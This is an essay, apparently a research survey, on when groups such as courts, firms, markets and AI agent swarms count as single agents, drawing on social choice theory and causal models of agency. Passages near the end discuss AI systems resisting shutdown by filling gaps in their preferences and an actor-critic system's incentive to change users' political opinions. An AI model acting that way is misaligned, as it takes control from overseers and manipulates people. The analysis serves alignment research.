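A group that wants consistent views therefore has to give something up. Its members can talk until their opinions are closer, but then the procedure works only for groups that agree enough. One member can make the final decision, which violates anonymity. Or the group can give up completeness and accept only what a large majority supports. With three propositions, guaranteeing consistency this way takes more than two-thirds of the votes. For three judges that means all of them, so the court in the table would settle nothing. List and Pettit think most groups run like this couldn't get anything done.

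### Voting on the premises

The other practical option is to drop systematicity and let the group's answers to some questions determine its answers to others. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes only on the premises and accepts whatever conclusion follows. The court finds a valid contract and a breach, so it holds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges would find no liability.

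The gap can be wider than this. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support buying it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose buying the guard. But two employees accept each claim, so under a premise-based procedure the company buys it.

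In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that we can't always tell what a group thinks about a proposition from what its members think about it. In the court example, if judges 2 and 3 had rejected both premises instead of one each, all three judges would have the same opinion on liability as before, but the court would clear the defendant. Its view on liability depends on everything the judges think about the case, including the premises. The members' judgments and the procedure still determine what the group thinks, so List and Pettit don't take this to mean that the group exists mysteriously apart from its members.

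AI agents could produce the same gap. Suppose three agents review a software update, and their system installs it if a majority finds the code correct and a majority finds it secure. If they vote like the judges, the system installs an update that two of the three would have rejected. A tester who asked each agent separately whether to install the update would predict the wrong result.

List and Pettit point out that nothing marks a question as a premise independently of what people believe. The court could have kept its majority vote on liability and concluded that one of the premises was false. Its view would then have been different even though the judges and their opinions were the same, so whoever designs the procedure and picks the premises has a good deal of power over what the group believes.

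### Objections to group agents

An individualist can accept all this and still see no need for a group agent, since anyone who knew the six votes on the premises and the court's rule could work out the verdict. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's main inference is invalid. Even if a group often believes things that few of its members believe, and its beliefs depend on what they think about other matters, we might still be able to predict the group's beliefs from facts about its members.

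The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes another individualist reply. If the judges follow the premise-based rule because each wants the court to be consistent, their own intentions explain its consistency, and there is no reason to say that the court has a mind of its own.

Both replies are convincing for a group of three, whose members we could simply ask, but less so for a large organisation with a long record. A lawyer may be able to predict a court's next ruling from its past rulings without knowing what any judge privately thinks, even after half the judges have retired. Dennett's Martians, who predict particle by particle, would miss this kind of pattern. A group that passes Dennett's test is still an agent even if someone with unlimited information could predict it another way. But the discursive dilemma alone doesn't show that any particular group passes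 the test.

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez has a different objection, which Fourie (2026) summarises in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Velasquez holds that people have real intentions because they have conscious minds that contain them, while a corporation has only "as-if" intentions. We may describe a corporation by analogy with a person, or the law may treat it like one, but its actions always originate in its members.

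On this view, a group's goals are a fiction, though they can be a very useful one. Neither Dennett's test nor List's requires consciousness, and List thinks existing group agents almost certainly have no experiences. The objection is also somewhat weaker when the members are AI systems. Velasquez traces a corporation's acts back to people because people have the real intentions. If language models have no conscious minds either, their intentions are as much a fiction as the group's, and his argument gives no reason to prefer explanations in terms of the members.

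### What acting together requires of the members

List and Pettit's conditions don't require the members to care about the group's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a graduate student during the Cold War whose research the United States funds to win the space race. The student belongs to the country and helps it, but only wants a career and a mortgage. By contrast, two people who paint a house together are each committed to getting it painted. John Searle, Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert try to explain what this commitment consists of.

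Searle (1990), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, imagines people in a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and then the same people making the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle thinks the difference is in their heads. Each dancer has a "we-intention", which she could express as "we are running to the shelter", and she runs as her part in it. He holds that we-intentions are primitive, meaning that they can't be reduced to a set of ordinary intentions of the form "I intend".

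Searle supports this with the example of a business-school class that has read Adam Smith. Each graduate intends to get rich, believes that this is how to do his part in helping humanity, and believes that the others are doing the same. The graduates seem to have all the individual intentions and beliefs that a simpler theory would require, but they aren't working together. However, Searle's theory allows one person to have a we-intention alone, for example while hallucinating that others are helping to push a car, so something more has to connect the members of a group.

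Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds that connection from ordinary intentions. Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston. In his account:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel there together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly because the other intends it too, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
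4. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if the other does, and drop it if the other does.
5. All of this is more or less out in the open.

The third condition is there because people who agree only on the general aim can still get in each other's way. If one person plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, they don't share an intention to paint it. People who do share an intention can still have different reasons for taking part. Bratman claims only that his conditions are enough for acting together, and allows that people might do so through some other mechanism. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) also limits the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so it covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor.

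Gilbert thinks Bratman leaves out what the members of a group owe one another. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack strides off ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment between them. They create it by each showing that they are ready to be committed, and neither can cancel it alone. A brief exchange can be enough to create one, as in the example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, where one person asks "Want to X?" and the other says "Sure".

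Many philosophers think the claim that nobody can withdraw alone is too strong. Bratman also doubts that acting together always creates obligations. If two people raid a village together and one is lazy about looting, the other has no moral right to complain. Gilbert replies that the lazy raider has a non-moral obligation to his partner.

A market doesn't meet the conditions of any of the three accounts. Traders watch one another closely, but a trader doesn't normally intend that "we" arrive at a price. Their plans needn't fit together, since one trader's plan may depend on ruining another's. A trader who goes home early has wronged nobody. A buyer and a seller who sign a contract do make a commitment to each other, but it covers only their own deal.

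A group of language-model agents could plausibly meet Bratman's conditions. If the agents write down and share their plans, investigators can check whether each agent changes its plan when another's changes, helps one that is stuck, and gives up the joint task when the others do. An agent that only completes tasks assigned by a coordinating program may intend nothing beyond those tasks. A swarm run this way resembles the orchestra, so Bratman's account doesn't cover it. The swarm could still be an agent by List's test, since the coordinator can keep a record of the current situation and a goal for the whole group, and its members would then be in the position of the graduate student.

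Gilbert's account is harder to apply. AI agents can easily say "Want to X?" and "Sure", and one can rebuke another for dropping out. Gilbert says in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that larger groups pose no problem for her view, so the size of a swarm needn't matter. But we can't tell from the transcript whether one program owes another anything. Searle's account is harder still, because an agent that writes "we" may only be imitating how people write about teamwork. Behaviour still provides some evidence, because if the rain stops halfway, Searle's picnickers will probably slow down and his dancers will keep going.

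### List on AI systems and responsibility

List (2021) suggests that group agents are a special case of AI in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. An agent could run on a brain, a computer or an organisation, and List expects technology to blur the boundaries between these.

List compares group agents with AI systems mainly because both can do harm for which no human seems fully responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this shortfall a responsibility gap, and thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed it. He expects AI systems to create similar gaps, because a system can cause harm even when its makers, owners and operators have all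 been careful.

For List, an agent can be responsible only if it can judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgments, has the information it needs to make them, and has control over what it does. He acknowledges that wanting someone to blame is not enough to make a system a fit target for blame. In his view, some corporations qualify because they have procedures, such as ethics committees, for making and acting on moral judgments. He thought that AI systems could qualify in principle, though he did not claim that any did in 2021. People would still be responsible for their part in designing, authorising or operating the system.

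List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives accept full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his paper, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that assigning liability to a group closes the responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold that group responsible.

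The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a company's members make up the company and so determine what it thinks and does, whereas an AI system's designers only cause it to exist. List therefore needs the discursive dilemma to argue that a company's attitudes are not just those of its people, but needs no such argument for a single AI system. A swarm of AI agents involves both relationships, since people design the agents and the agents make up the swarm. List notes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have mostly looked at how the agents interact, and less at whether the whole system is an agent. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, found that there was still little guidance on when to evaluate the individual systems and when to evaluate the collective.

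## When can many decision-makers be modelled as one?

A group agent needs goals as well as beliefs, and combining people's preferences can go wrong in much the same way as combining their judgments does in the discursive dilemma. The Marquis de Condorcet published the standard example in 1785. In the version below, three people choose one of three prizes to own jointly.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
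|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Suppose the group owns C and decides every trade by majority vote. A dealer offers B in exchange for C and a dollar, and persons 1 and 2 accept. The dealer then offers A for B and another dollar, which persons 1 and 3 accept, and finally C for A and a third dollar, which persons 2 and 3 accept. The group owns C again and is three dollars poorer. All three people would have rejected the series if they had foreseen it, so the trick works only on a group that considers one trade at a time.

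No ranking of the prizes predicts these choices. Schwartz points out in *Cycles and Social Choice* that whatever such a group picks, some voters have the power to replace it with something they like more. The result also depends on the order of the votes. If the group votes between A and B first, and then between the winner and C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up with B. Whoever chooses the order can get any of the three, so an outsider would learn more by studying that person than by asking what the group wants.

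### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one procedure, and people have proposed many others. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that none of them fully solves the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, once there are three or more options, no procedure for turning the members' rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings the members might have.
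- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every group, but a particular group can still have consistent preferences. For example, if each member of a five-person committee has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it, majority voting never produces a cycle. A thousand copies of one AI model that all rank the options identically would also have consistent preferences as a group.

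"Dictator" is a technical term here for a member whose preferences always match the group's choices. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three that includes Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. He and his neighbour always form a majority, so he counts as a dictator, although he only follows. So even if a group's choices always match one member's, that member may not be in charge.

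The economist James Buchanan objected to the second condition. He argued that we expect consistency of a person, but that Arrow had no good reason to demand it of a society. His objection is fair when applied to democracy, which can work well without a single ranking. But it also supports the sceptics about group agents, since a society that doesn't need consistent preferences may not have them.

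### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow let procedures use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by also considering how people choose between gambles. An expected-utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the largest total. Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group chooses this way, that the group does too, that everybody uses the same probabilities, and that the group goes along with its members whenever they all agree. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs (give or take a constant):

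*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

The proof starts from the requirement that the group be indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on theirs. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each member values the coin toss halfway between the two, and so must the group. With a biased coin, the value is an average weighted by the coin's probabilities, for members and group alike. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities has this property.

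Suppose a firm's sales and safety teams have to decide about a new product, with invented utilities.

| | Sales | Safety | Sum with equal weights | Sum if sales counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Delay | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Cancel | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The firm delays if the weights are equal and launches now if sales gets triple weight. An outsider who inferred the weights from a few decisions could predict the rest, including choices between gambles, by treating the firm as one agent with one goal. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, which might reflect bargaining power or somebody's idea of fairness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that economists and philosophers have argued at length about what the theorem means for ethics.

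### When members have different beliefs

Harsanyi's assumption that everybody uses the same probabilities is essential. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, showed that if members disagree about probabilities, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity must have a dictator (summarised in Nakamura 2025, *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*).

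To see why, suppose the sales team thinks the product has a 90% chance of working and the safety team thinks it has a 10% chance. Some bets on the product matter only to the sales team, so the firm has to accept the ones that team likes and refuse the ones it dislikes. To do this at all possible odds, the firm must put the chance at 90%. Other bets matter only to the safety team, and by the same reasoning the firm must put the chance at 10%. It can't do both, so it must ignore one team's wishes. The argument works only if each team cares about some things that the other doesn't, which is usually true.

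Nakamura considers members who are vague about probabilities, in that they entertain many and find some more plausible than others. He proves that the group still has to ignore somebody, even if the members' views are similar, unless there is one set of probabilities that every member considers among the most plausible.

An outsider can still treat such a group as one agent for practical purposes. If one team puts the chance of an event at 50% and the other at 51%, they disagree only about bets with odds in that narrow gap, so a model that assumes the firm has a single belief will rarely make wrong predictions. AI agents that read the same notes might have beliefs this close, but human departments that guard their information from one another often don't.

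*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) reports that Mongin himself advised combining the members' opinions before combining their preferences. The firm could average the two teams' estimates, put the chance at 50%, and then weigh what each team wants. But it would then sometimes refuse what everybody asks for. Suppose the teams want to bet their bonuses against each other and pay a small fee to do so. Both expect to win, but the firm expects only to lose the fee. Refusing seems reasonable, since both teams want the bet only because they disagree about the product.

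### Gorman and the representative consumer

Economists have asked a similar question about shoppers. They often model all the consumers in a country as one "representative" consumer with the country's total income. William Gorman worked out in 1953 when this is exactly right. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, write his requirement as

*D*(*p*, Σ*y*ᵢ) = Σ*D*ᵢ(*p*, *y*ᵢ).

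Here *p* stands for prices, *y*ᵢ is person *i*'s income, *D*ᵢ is what that person buys and *D* is what the representative buys. The two sides have to match for every way of dividing the total income among people. This happens only if everyone would spend an extra dollar on the same goods.

Most groups fail this test. Suppose A spends 80% of her wealth on food and B spends 20% of his.

| A's wealth | B's wealth | A's food | B's food | Total food |
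|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| 20 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Prices and total wealth are the same in every row. A single shopper with 100 to spend would have no reason to buy 50 of food one day and 68 the next, so the pair cannot be modelled as a single shopper.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, say that Gorman's representative almost never exists, but they describe an exception. A group does buy what one consumer would if each person would buy twice as much of everything with twice the income, and each person's share of total income stays fixed. As long as A and B have half the income each, they shop like one person who spends half of everything on food. If some of B's income goes to A instead, they shop like a different person. Whether one consumer is a good model therefore depends on how stable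 the division of income is. Cherchye, Crawford and De Rock tested Gorman's condition on a panel of Spanish households and found strong evidence that even a small set of representative consumers could not stand in for them.

Families are a better case. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev note that if the members of a household redistribute income to maximise its welfare, they behave under mild assumptions like a single consumer. If A and B did this, it wouldn't matter who received the money, because they would move it to wherever their joint plan needed it. This suggests checking whether AI agents in a group pass money, computing time or access to whichever member can use it best, and keep doing so when somebody changes who starts with what.

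A group that does have a utility function may still be a different kind of agent from its members. Jackson and Yariv give the example of people who share a reward and each have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that their reluctance to risk a given fraction of the reward doesn't depend on its size. If two such people have risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, where 0 means indifference to risk, and the group adds up their utilities with equal weights, its risk aversion is 0.5 when the reward is 1 but only 0.24 when the reward is 100. The group becomes bolder because the bolder person's utility makes up more of the sum as the reward grows, even though neither person's attitude to risk changes. Somebody who tested this group with small rewards would underestimate the risks it would take with large ones.

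### What does the market want?

Gorman asked when total demand looks like one consumer's. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu asked how strange total demand can be if each consumer is perfectly sensible. Their answer concerns excess demand, which is what people want to buy at given prices minus what they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties carry over from individuals to the whole market:

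- Small changes in prices cause only small changes in demand.
- The value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that any pattern with these three properties is the total demand of some set of textbook consumers, except at prices very close to zero. So consumers as a group may buy *x* when they could have bought *y*, and later buy *y* when they could have bought *x*, which no single textbook consumer would do. There may also be several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and nothing guarantees that the market will settle at any of them.

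So the sentence "the market wants lower interest rates" may be false even when every trader has clear and consistent goals, because there may be no single goal that fits what the traders do together. The theorem shows that the consistency of each trader's goals is not evidence that the market has a goal. That evidence has to come from how the market behaves, or from facts about how the traders' tastes and incomes are related. The theorem doesn't show that real markets lack consistent goals, because the consumers who would produce a given odd pattern of market behaviour may not exist.

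Kirman warns that even if a single modelled consumer predicts a group's purchases, it may stop doing so after a new rule is introduced, because the rule may affect some people more than others. He cites a study of limits on borrowing to buy shares. These limits constrain only some investors, so anybody who predicted their effect from the old representative investor's response would get the wrong answer.

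Kirman gives an example from Michael Jerison in which two people receive fixed shares of total income, and a representative's choices match their total purchases. The representative prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, but both people prefer *b*. This can happen because economists infer the representative's preferences from total purchases, which don't show who gets what. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) therefore distinguishes a representative who only predicts what a group buys from one whose preferences also track its members' welfare.

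A representative who correctly predicts the group's choices passes Dennett's test, so the pair in this example can count as a collective agent, but its goal would make both members worse off. The worry that a network of AI systems and firms might pursue something that none of its members wants is therefore logically coherent.

### Committees with vetoes

The dealer who made three dollars from Condorcet's voters would make nothing from a group in which every member has a veto. Such a group accepts a trade only if it leaves every member at least as well off, so no series of trades can return the group to where it started with less money. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used this fact in his essay "Why Subagents?" to question a common argument that any system that can't be exploited must be maximising a utility function.

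His example is a committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Nobody can exploit it, yet it has no preference between the two, so its preferences are incomplete. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent committee would swap for a small bribe. If the committee starts with no pizza and has to choose, its preferences don't determine which one it picks, and an outsider needs to know how it is run to predict its choice.

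Wentworth thought markets behave like a committee in which every member has a veto. A and B will trade food and money when both gain, but they won't both agree to move from a 50–50 split of their wealth to an 80–20 split, or back again. He also showed that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, can be represented by some committee with vetoes, and he suggested that human minds might work this way. But the mathematics shows only that a system behaves as if it had a committee inside. A single agent might have gaps in its preferences for other reasons, such as lacking the information to compare two options.

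Vetoes appear in Arrow's framework as well. Allan Gibbard kept Arrow's other conditions but slightly relaxed the demand for a full ranking. He required only that if the group strictly prefers A to B and B to C, it also strictly prefers A to C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the only procedures left are oligarchies, in which the group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and each oligarch can block any change he or she dislikes.

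Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes avoids certain losses but misses certain gains, and that its members have a reason to fix this. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
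| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David have a pizza and get random offers to replace it, which either of them can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They could do better with a contract in which John accepts the change from mushroom to anchovy and David accepts the change from anchovy to pepperoni.

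The exchange has to be balanced, so John and David make their promises random. In an example with invented numbers, they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30% without a contract. John's promise moves 20 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy. David's would then move 40 points from anchovy to pepperoni, twice as much as John's, so they toss a coin beforehand to decide whether David's promise applies. On average they get mushroom 10% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 50%. David's expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.3, and John's from 1.9 to 2.1.

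Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function already describes the group. A group whose members keep signing contracts that benefit them all should therefore end up acting as a single utility maximiser. If economists are right that most markets have no representative agent, someone should be able to make a lot of money by arranging the missing contracts.

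Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, which suggests that the contracts are hard to write or enforce. Wentworth and Lorell call their argument informal and list several gaps. It assumes that the members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts, and that their preferences over trades don't change as time runs out or news arrives. It also assumes that the members expect the same offers, so differing beliefs are again a problem, though Wentworth and Lorell hope that bets or insurance might deal with it.

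The boards in Critch's production web would all gain from a binding agreement, but they have no way to make one. If AI systems are better than people at making promises that others can rely on, such agreements will become easier. That could help firms slow down together, but by Wentworth and Lorell's argument it would also make a group of separate systems more like one agent. Their argument also casts doubt on Elliott Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown, because a system that gains by filling those gaps may do so.

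### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks a group of agents can do better than merge into one utility maximiser. In *Coalitional agency* he considers the view that as AI systems become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic until each system pursues one narrow thing. He suggests that AI systems might prevent this themselves, since agents usually have reason to protect the goals they already have. Ngo later included the idea in a search for a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that applies equally to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country.

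His objection to Harsanyi's theorem uses the example of dividing a cake. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each additional slice is worth as much to them as the last. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, the agent either gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent to how it is divided. They could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever loses will want to back out.

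Critics replied that the example is not a fair test of the theorem. If Alice and Bob value every slice equally, each should be happy to gamble, and their joint agent can give the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. If, more realistically, each extra slice is worth less to them than the last, maximising a weighted sum will split the cake anyway. Ngo accepted these points but answered that the deal is fragile, because Alice and Bob both gain by lying about how much it costs to supply them, and the one who learns that no more cake is coming has little reason to stay. The disagreement is over whether lying and broken promises are mere details or central to how groups work, as they plainly are in human institutions.

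Ngo therefore suggests that agents should bargain over how to make decisions, and choose procedures in which honesty is each agent's best strategy. His model is "I cut, you choose", although a cutter who knows the other person's tastes can still take advantage of them. Other simple procedures include giving each member control over one type of decision, voting between two options, and letting one member choose who decides. A procedure can also handle situations that its members did not foresee. But it may have no beliefs or goals of its own, so the members could have a stable and fair arrangement without being a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues have tried to test whether a particular voting rule makes its voters into a collective agent.

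Ngo also works from the opposite direction to recover beliefs and goals. He starts with active inference, a theory that describes agents as acting and perceiving to keep their observations close to what they expect, and asks how the parts of such an agent could disagree without cheating one another. He proposes a prediction market for beliefs, in which parts that predict well gain influence, and auctions for actions, in which parts bid for the right to carry out a plan. For values, he proposes a vote in which each option wins with probability equal to its share of the ballots. Because the result is random, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, and two voters who fear each other's favourites have a reason to switch to a compromise.

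Ngo's main conjecture is that idealised agents bargaining over a procedure would often arrive at something like this design. The group's beliefs would then be the prices in its market, and its goals would be the results of its votes. He has no proof, but as partial support he cites earlier work by Critch, in which agents with different beliefs agree to bet their future influence on who is right. Betting also avoids Mongin's problem, because members' weights in the group's utility function change as events prove some of them right and others wrong.

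*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) works out a related idea mathematically. It represents an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, and combines agents by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of that agent's weight:

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) · *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ · … · *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ,

where the weights β add up to 1 and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two agents with equal weights each give about 90% to an outcome they share, 10% to a private outcome of their own and 0.1% to the other's. The combination gives 98% to the shared outcome and about 1% to each private one. If an agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives it, both agents do better under the combination than alone.

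The paper proves that for any weights that don't all go to one member, there are agents who would all benefit from combining. The proof only shows that such agents exist, and the ones it uses already want nearly the same thing. It doesn't show that agents with seriously conflicting goals would gain by combining, or that they would choose to. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of only 5 to 10 full-time researchers work on this question and related approaches.

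## How can a causal model test whether a group acts as one agent?

An observer has to see how two selfish firms that cooperate respond to changes in their circumstances to tell them from one agent with a joint goal. A causal model describes the effects of such changes. Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed causal model of all the members with a simpler one that treats the group as a single agent. They count the group as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what happens when conditions change. This is close to a mathematical version of Dennett's test, and it leaves out the intentions and commitments that interest Bratman and Gilbert.

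### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combines causal modelling with game theory in a model called a causal game. In the paper's example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system, with data on the worker's education but not their temperament, then decides whether to offer them a job.

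In a diagram of this game, temperament is a chance variable, the two choices are decision variables, and each side's payoff is a utility variable. Arrows show which variables affect which others. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. The hiring decision is made without knowing temperament, so there is no arrow from temperament to that decision.

This diagram doesn't explain why the players choose as they do, so each variable also gets a mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable takes its value. For temperament, the mechanism is the share *p* of workers who are hard-working. For a decision, it is the rule that the player follows, such as "hire only graduates". Arrows between mechanisms show what each rule depends on.

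Suppose every worker goes to university, so the firm learns nothing from a degree. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If a fraction *p* of workers are hard workers, hiring is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and rejecting is worth −*p*, so the firm should hire whenever *p* is above one third. If *p* falls from a half to a quarter, a rational firm that learns of this will stop hiring.

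A change shows what the players want only if it alters a mechanism and leaves them time to respond. Suppose the firm hires only graduates. If somebody keeps one worker out of university after the firm has settled on this rule, the firm rejects her. But if the government closes every university and the firm hears about it in advance, the firm will drop the rule, provided that *p* is above one third.

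### When a mechanism counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It can head left or right, but it slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by heading right and 30% of the time by heading left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will head left. It will also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. By contrast, a rock that is the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

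Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as a mechanism together with a utility function *U*. The mechanism is an agent with that utility if, in every context *c*, it settles on a rule *r* that maximises

E[*U* | *r*, *c*],

the expected utility of following *r* in that context. The context consists of the settings of all the other mechanisms, including the other players' rules. This standard of rationality is the best response from game theory. The framework also allows others, such as doing well enough.

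The definition is too broad. If *U* equals 7 whatever happens, every rule has the same expected utility, so every rule is a best response and the rock is a perfectly rational agent. Describing the rock this way never leads to a false prediction only because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its response to the same inputs differs between at least two contexts. The rock and Dennett's lectern both fail this condition.

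The definition still has a loophole. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and who might water less if somebody replaced the grass with a kind that needs less water. He is an agent in the intended sense. But grass can adapt to Mr Jones too. If he waters sparingly, for example, it can grow deeper roots and then respond differently to water. The grass then counts as a non-trivial agent if its utility is constant, because every behaviour gives it the same utility. Anyone who applies the definition therefore still has to check that the proposed utility function rules some behaviour out.

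### Causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that correctly predicts how a more detailed one behaves, including under interventions. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes two ways of working out the effect of a change. We can make the change in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or make the corresponding change directly in the simple model. The simple model is sound if the two results always agree.

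The same paper uses a total made up of two parts to show that some summaries fail. Total cholesterol, for example, consists mostly of two kinds that have different effects on the heart, so the effect of a 10% rise in the total depends on which kind rises. But averages of many small variables can behave as proper causal variables in certain models, as *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves.

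Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, distinguish several versions of the idea. Jørgensen and colleagues extend it to models with mechanism variables and call the result a mechanized abstraction. It requires a translation with three parts. The first states which detailed variables lie behind each simple one. The second, τ, translates the values of variables, and the third, ω, translates changes to mechanisms. If *V* stands for the detailed variables and *V*\* for the simple ones, then for every change *y* that ω covers,

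P(τ(*V*)) in the detailed model after *y* = P(*V*\*) in the simple model after ω(*y*).

We can change the members' circumstances, let them settle into an equilibrium and summarise what they do. We can also translate the change into terms of the group and let the simple model settle. Both procedures must give the same probabilities, including when we change nothing. If the members could settle into more than one equilibrium, the simple model must allow the same possibilities. The abstraction is "strong" if every change we could make in the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

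On this account, a group is a collective agent when a model of this kind contains a single mechanism that responds rationally to a utility function for the whole group.

### The actor-critic puzzle

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for good results. The actor chooses an action, the action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes. The critic's utility increases as its prediction gets closer to the actual reward, so neither part has the reward itself as its utility.

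Suppose action 0 leads to a good state 20% of the time and action 1 does so 80% of the time. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and 0.74 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If the experimenters swap the rewards of the two states and let the critic learn, the predictions also swap and the actor chooses action 0, so its choice depends on the reward even though the reward was never its goal.

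Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with noticing that this is a problem for a standard method of analysing incentives. Under that method, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. In a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent, which looks reasonable at first, neither the state nor the reward lies on such a path. The method therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, although it is. If the state were a person's political opinions and the reward were clicks, an engineer who relied on this analysis would miss the system's incentive to change those opinions.

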